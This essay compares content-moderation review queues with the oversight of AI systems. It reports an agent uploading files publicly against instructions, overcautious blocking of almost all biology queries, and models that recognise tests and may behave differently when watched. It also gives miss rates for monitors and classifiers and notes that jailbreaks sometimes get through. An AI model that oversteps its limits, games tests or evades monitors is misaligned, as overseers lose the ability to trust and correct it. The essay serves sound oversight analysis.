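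Facebook's published work shows how a deadline can distort the ranking of cases for review. Makhijani and colleagues describe a queue that ranked each case by the estimated probability that it was urgent, plus a weight α times a term that grew with waiting time. When they raised α in simulations, the queue missed fewer of the company's internal deadlines, but urgent cases waited longer. A legal deadline with heavy fines would push a company to set α high.

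In a comparison of two ways to divide reviewers among 51 queues, strict ranking, which finishes the most important group of queues first, achieved more when reviewers were scarce. With more reviewers, reserving a fixed share of reviews for each group worked better.

Views are hard to predict, so it can be better to wait before reviewing a post. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reviewer can check one post per period. A text post and a video arrive each period. The text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. The video does 3 units in its first period, after which it is equally likely to do no more harm or to do 6 units in each of the next four periods.

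The video's expected harm is 15 and the text post's is 10. A company that ranks by current or expected harm will review every new video and no text posts, which allows 10 units of harm per period. If it instead waits one period and reviews only the videos that take off, it has time to review half of the text posts. Harm then falls to 8 units per period, with 3 from new videos and 5 from unreviewed text posts.

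Platforms commonly rank posts for review by the probability of a violation, either alone or multiplied by recent or predicted future views. Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work for Meta, instead add recent views to predicted future views. They cap the prediction because reviewers can still catch a post later if it starts to spread. They simulated this rule with real viewing histories from YouTube and invented violation probabilities. It reduced views of violating posts by at least 3.6%, or matched existing rules with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. A one-hour legal limit would remove much of this advantage, since the company couldn't wait to see which posts spread.

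A company also has to decide when the queue is too long to add another case. Under the rule that Lykouris and Weng propose, which sends fewer posts to reviewers as the queue grows, a post goes to a person if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period if software decides, ℓ is the number of periods in which people will view the post, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β is a weight that the company sets. They simulated 500,000 periods in which review capacity regularly fell from nine reviewers to two. Their rule performed close to the best possible with that capacity, while five rules that did not take the queue into account did much worse. The simulation assumed that reviewers never err, which favours any rule that uses reviewers well.

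### Why some reviews must be random

If the software wrongly rates a kind of post as almost certainly harmless, r will be close to zero and those posts will never reach the top of the ranking. Nobody will then discover the mistake, and the software will get no new examples to learn from.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures this problem for language models that answer financial questions. When reviewers could check 20% of answers, checking those with the most visible uncertainty caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors. Checking answers at random would have caught about 20%. Tools that examined the models' internal activity caught 26% to 40%.

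In another simulation by Lykouris and Weng, 95% of posts of one type were harmful, but the software initially had no data showing this. The rule for choosing which posts to review ranked them only by the benefit of correcting the current post, and another type always ranked higher. Reviewers therefore saw no posts of the first type in 100,000 periods, and the software never learned that most of them were harmful. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving a place in the queue for posts whose review would improve the software's predictions.

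That reserved place went to types of post that the software classified with low confidence. Finding its confident mistakes requires a random sample, in which every post has a known chance of selection. A simple random sample would contain very few violations, so a company can sample more heavily where it expects them, as in this invented example of a million posts that software left up.

| Software's score | Posts left up | Posts sampled | Violations found | Estimated violations in the whole group |
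|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Very low | 950,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 950 |

Almost half of the estimated missed violations are in the group the software rated safest. The second estimate is very rough, because finding one violation in 1,000 sampled posts is consistent with anywhere from about 24 to 5,300 violations in the whole group. But without the sample, the company would have no estimate. If it found an unfamiliar kind of violation, it could search for similar posts.

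A randomly chosen post has a very low review value, so a company that always follows its ranking will never pick one. To review a random sample, it has to set time aside. One per cent of the invented team's capacity would cover about 800 sampled posts a month. Nobody has reported these posts, so they have no legal deadline, and a company under pressure will be tempted to move the reviewers assigned to them to urgent notices first. A law that penalised high error rates could require the sample, since the regulator would need it to measure the violations that the company missed.

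## What does this imply for overseeing AI systems with few reviewers?

Companies that run AI models have a similar problem. Their models produce far more answers and actions than people could check, so software decides most of what to allow. The time limit usually comes from the product rather than a law. Someone who asks a chatbot a question expects an answer within seconds, and an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands or using websites, may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Nearly all requests and actions are harmless, so the base rate of harm is low here too.

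### Requests that nobody has time to read

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. No reviewer could read a request before the user expects an answer, so the classifiers' thresholds determine what happens to the request.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) published both error rates for an earlier system. They tested it on synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If ten requests in a million came from people trying to make a weapon, classifiers with those error rates would stop nine or ten of them, along with about 3,800 harmless requests.

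The figures for newer models are less complete. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's early data, over 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch to a weaker model. The remaining sessions include both justified and unjustified switches, and the figure doesn't show how much misuse got through. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on its GPT-5.6 Sol model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The increase could reflect better recall, a lower threshold or more attempts at misuse.

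Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives in biology when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons: misuse could be catastrophic, and a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In its tests, the update cut biology-related switches by about 85%, so most of the earlier ones were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but does not report how often it misses them.

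Fable 5 could pass a flagged request to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5, so a blocked user could still get an answer. This is a middle option, like reducing a post's visibility while it waits for review. Reduced visibility hides lawful and unlawful posts equally, but a weaker model can explain a blood test almost as well as a stronger one while giving much less help with a weapon.

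An invented example shows who gains. Refusing a harmless request causes a loss of 1, and answering it with the weaker model causes a loss of 0.2. Answering a harmful request causes a loss of 1,000 with the stronger model and 50 with the weaker one. If the company can only answer with the stronger model or refuse, it should refuse when the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If it can also use the weaker model, the choices with the lowest expected loss are as follows.

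| Chance that the request is harmful | Without a weaker model | With a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02% | Full answer | Full answer |
| 0.02% to 0.1% | Full answer | Weaker answer |
| 0.1% to 1.6% | Refusal | Weaker answer |
| Above 1.6% | Refusal | Refusal |

The weaker model helps people whose requests the company would otherwise have refused, but some people who would have received a full answer now get a worse one.

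Users can complain about a safeguard only if they know about it. Anthropic initially hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which applied to requests about developing frontier language models. After criticism, it apologised, made the safeguard visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, as Fortune (2026) reports. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

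### Actions by agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no. But about 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

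Auto mode replaces most of these approvals with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check. A language model judges riskier actions using the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision. The hurried workers in Haduong and Smith's experiment, by contrast, were exposed to ChatGPT's plausible explanations. A quick first pass tends to block actions, and a slower second pass rechecks the ones it flagged.

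| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions allowed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false positives but lets through roughly two and a half to three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Those cases also exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

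In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Reviewers of intimate images have the same difficulty judging consent.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of every 100,000 actions the full system would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Its precision would be only 17%. That would be very poor for software that removes posts, but a wrongly blocked agent usually tries another approach. Because false positives do so little harm, Anthropic can set a low threshold.

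### Would a person have caught more?

A 97% approval rate, like a moderator's 99% confirmation rate, doesn't show how carefully people are checking, so Anthropic planted errors. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown.

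| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

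The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but the difference between 14% and 89% is too large for modest changes in the design to reverse.

Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each group it flagged. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have the higher rate of harm across all sessions.

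The classifier can also do much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling a job. The researchers varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%, and blocked about 20% of the harmless ones. These rates don't apply to everyday work, because the scenarios were deliberately difficult. Judging from the figures, 51 of the dangerous actions never reached the classifier because earlier rules had already let them through, so a better classifier wouldn't have stopped them.

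Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment suggests they will do this better if the program rarely interrupts them for anything else. Users may reject plans so often partly because they see fewer of them, though a plan may also contain more to object to than a single command.

### Alerts from monitoring

A company can also let an agent act and check for misbehaviour afterwards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents. The first layer is activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Next come a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least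 as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Even with this full coverage, the monitors could still miss much of the misbehaviour.

*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the system analysed tens of millions of agent runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts that required human review, many of them from deliberate tests. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. If the monitor had raised a false alert on one run in 1,000, 20 million runs would have produced 20,000 alerts, or more than 130 a day.

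Few alerts can mean that agents seldom misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. LLMBase reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported through formal channels. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the monitor's recall, because employees can report only what they notice. The monitor also reviewed runs within 30 minutes of their completion. That may be soon enough to limit the damage from a leaked password, but it is too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

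American investigators of child sexual abuse have had to deal with a flood of alerts. US law requires platforms to report apparent abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to the police. Software can generate these reports without any employee opening the file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police should have obtained a warrant before opening four files that Google had reported based on hash matches alone. Some other appeals courts disagree, but where such rulings apply, an employee who spends a few seconds viewing a file before it is reported can spare investigators from having to apply for a warrant.

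*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024) found that police officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports and struggled to identify the most urgent. The platforms had saved their own reviewers' time but made more work for the people who received the reports. An AI company that sends every automated alert to a small safety team, or to a regulator, could cause the same problem.

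### Checking every case, then a sample

A company can also begin with full human review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the software's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

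Only the first stage can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, the physician can still tell the patient to stop using the cream. The weekly sample mostly shows how often the software makes mistakes, because the physician never sees the prescriptions outside it.

How much the reviews reveal depends on how rare the mistakes are. If the software makes mistakes at a rate e, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that n reviewed prescriptions include at least one is

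P = 1 − (1 − e)^n

The last column below assumes a sample of 20 prescriptions a week, which is an invented number.

| Error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One year of weekly samples (1,040) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Reviewing the first 500 patients will almost certainly reveal an error that affects one patient in 100, but probably not one that affects one in 1,000. If physicians found no mistakes among the 500, the 95% upper limit for the error rate would still be about 0.6%, or one patient in 167. They would need to review about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 error.

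These calculations assume that the physician recognises every mistake. If physicians noticed only 14% of them, as the Claude Code testers did, the chance of finding a one-in-100 error within 500 patients would fall from 99% to about 49%. Physicians reviewing a short list of familiar treatments should notice far more, but planting errors would be an easy way to check.

The results also apply only to the version of the software that the physicians reviewed. A major update could introduce new mistakes, so it would make sense to return to full review for a while after one. If the number of patients grew tenfold while the sample stayed at 20 a week, a one-in-1,000 error would harm ten times as many people before anyone was likely to find it.

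### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Several AI laws set time limits for reporting incidents to the authorities, but not for deciding whether to allow a request or an action. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, though a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties until at least December 2027. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, cover developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI has also set itself voluntary targets in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and Fried and Sabin (2026) give the details in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

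| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days in general, 10 after a death, 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
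| New York's RAISE Act | The developer learns of a safety incident | 72 hours |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Staff assign the case to a track | 6 business days if ready for disclosure, 12 after a minor investigation |

A company can meet a reporting deadline before it reaches a final judgement. The EU Act expressly allows an incomplete first report, and OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. These deadlines therefore give companies little reason to let software decide which actions to allow. Reporting could still take up investigators' time, and a company that fears a fine for under-reporting might send the authorities every doubtful event.

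As with takedown deadlines, it matters which event starts the clock. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest of OpenAI's first six disclosed incidents happened the previous October, about 11 months before the company published it. The framework didn't exist then, but even now a company could take months to notice an incident and still report it within six days of classifying it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

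A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, which is part of the case for removing first and checking later. Wrongly blocking an AI agent's action is also usually easy to correct, but wrongly allowing one may not be. In one incident that Fried and Sabin describe, agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services despite instructions to use only local files. Deleting the upload wouldn't recover any copies that strangers had already made. A sensible fallback rule would therefore let an agent edit a draft without review but make it wait before it publishes or deletes anything important.

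Waiting is often possible because an agent can be stopped, unlike a post that is already spreading. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the program shuts down if no user is present. A company can also stop a whole system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI restored limited access after improving the model's training and monitoring.

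The queueing example is therefore too pessimistic for agents whose work can wait. It applies better to an agent defending a network against an attack, where waiting can also do harm. But commercial pressure may have a similar effect to a legal deadline. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Some of them may have been more productive anyway, but a company that believes the figure won't want its agents waiting overnight for approval.

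Test results are harder to interpret for AI models than for moderation software, because a capable model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that its results were complicated by models' growing ability to recognise tests, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses the problem. Planted errors can still show whether a human reviewer or a monitor catches bad actions, because a company can insert a recorded incident into the monitor's queue without involving the agent. But an agent that behaves well in a staged scenario may still behave badly in real work, so random samples of real activity matter more for AI systems than for moderation software.

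Appeals are also less useful. People may notice and complain when their post disappears or their coding agent keeps stopping, but they may never find out that an agent has leaked their data. Companies will therefore hear about wrongful blocks much more often than missed harms, and a company that tuned its classifier to reduce complaints would gradually allow more dangerous actions.

Random samples are unlikely to catch the rarest errors. If one action in a million could destroy a company's records, reviewing 1,000 actions would give about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. It is safer to restrict what the software can do. Nolla's software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so it can't prescribe a dangerous pill however badly it misjudges a patient. Auto mode's classifier is likewise designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets to an outside service.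 A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
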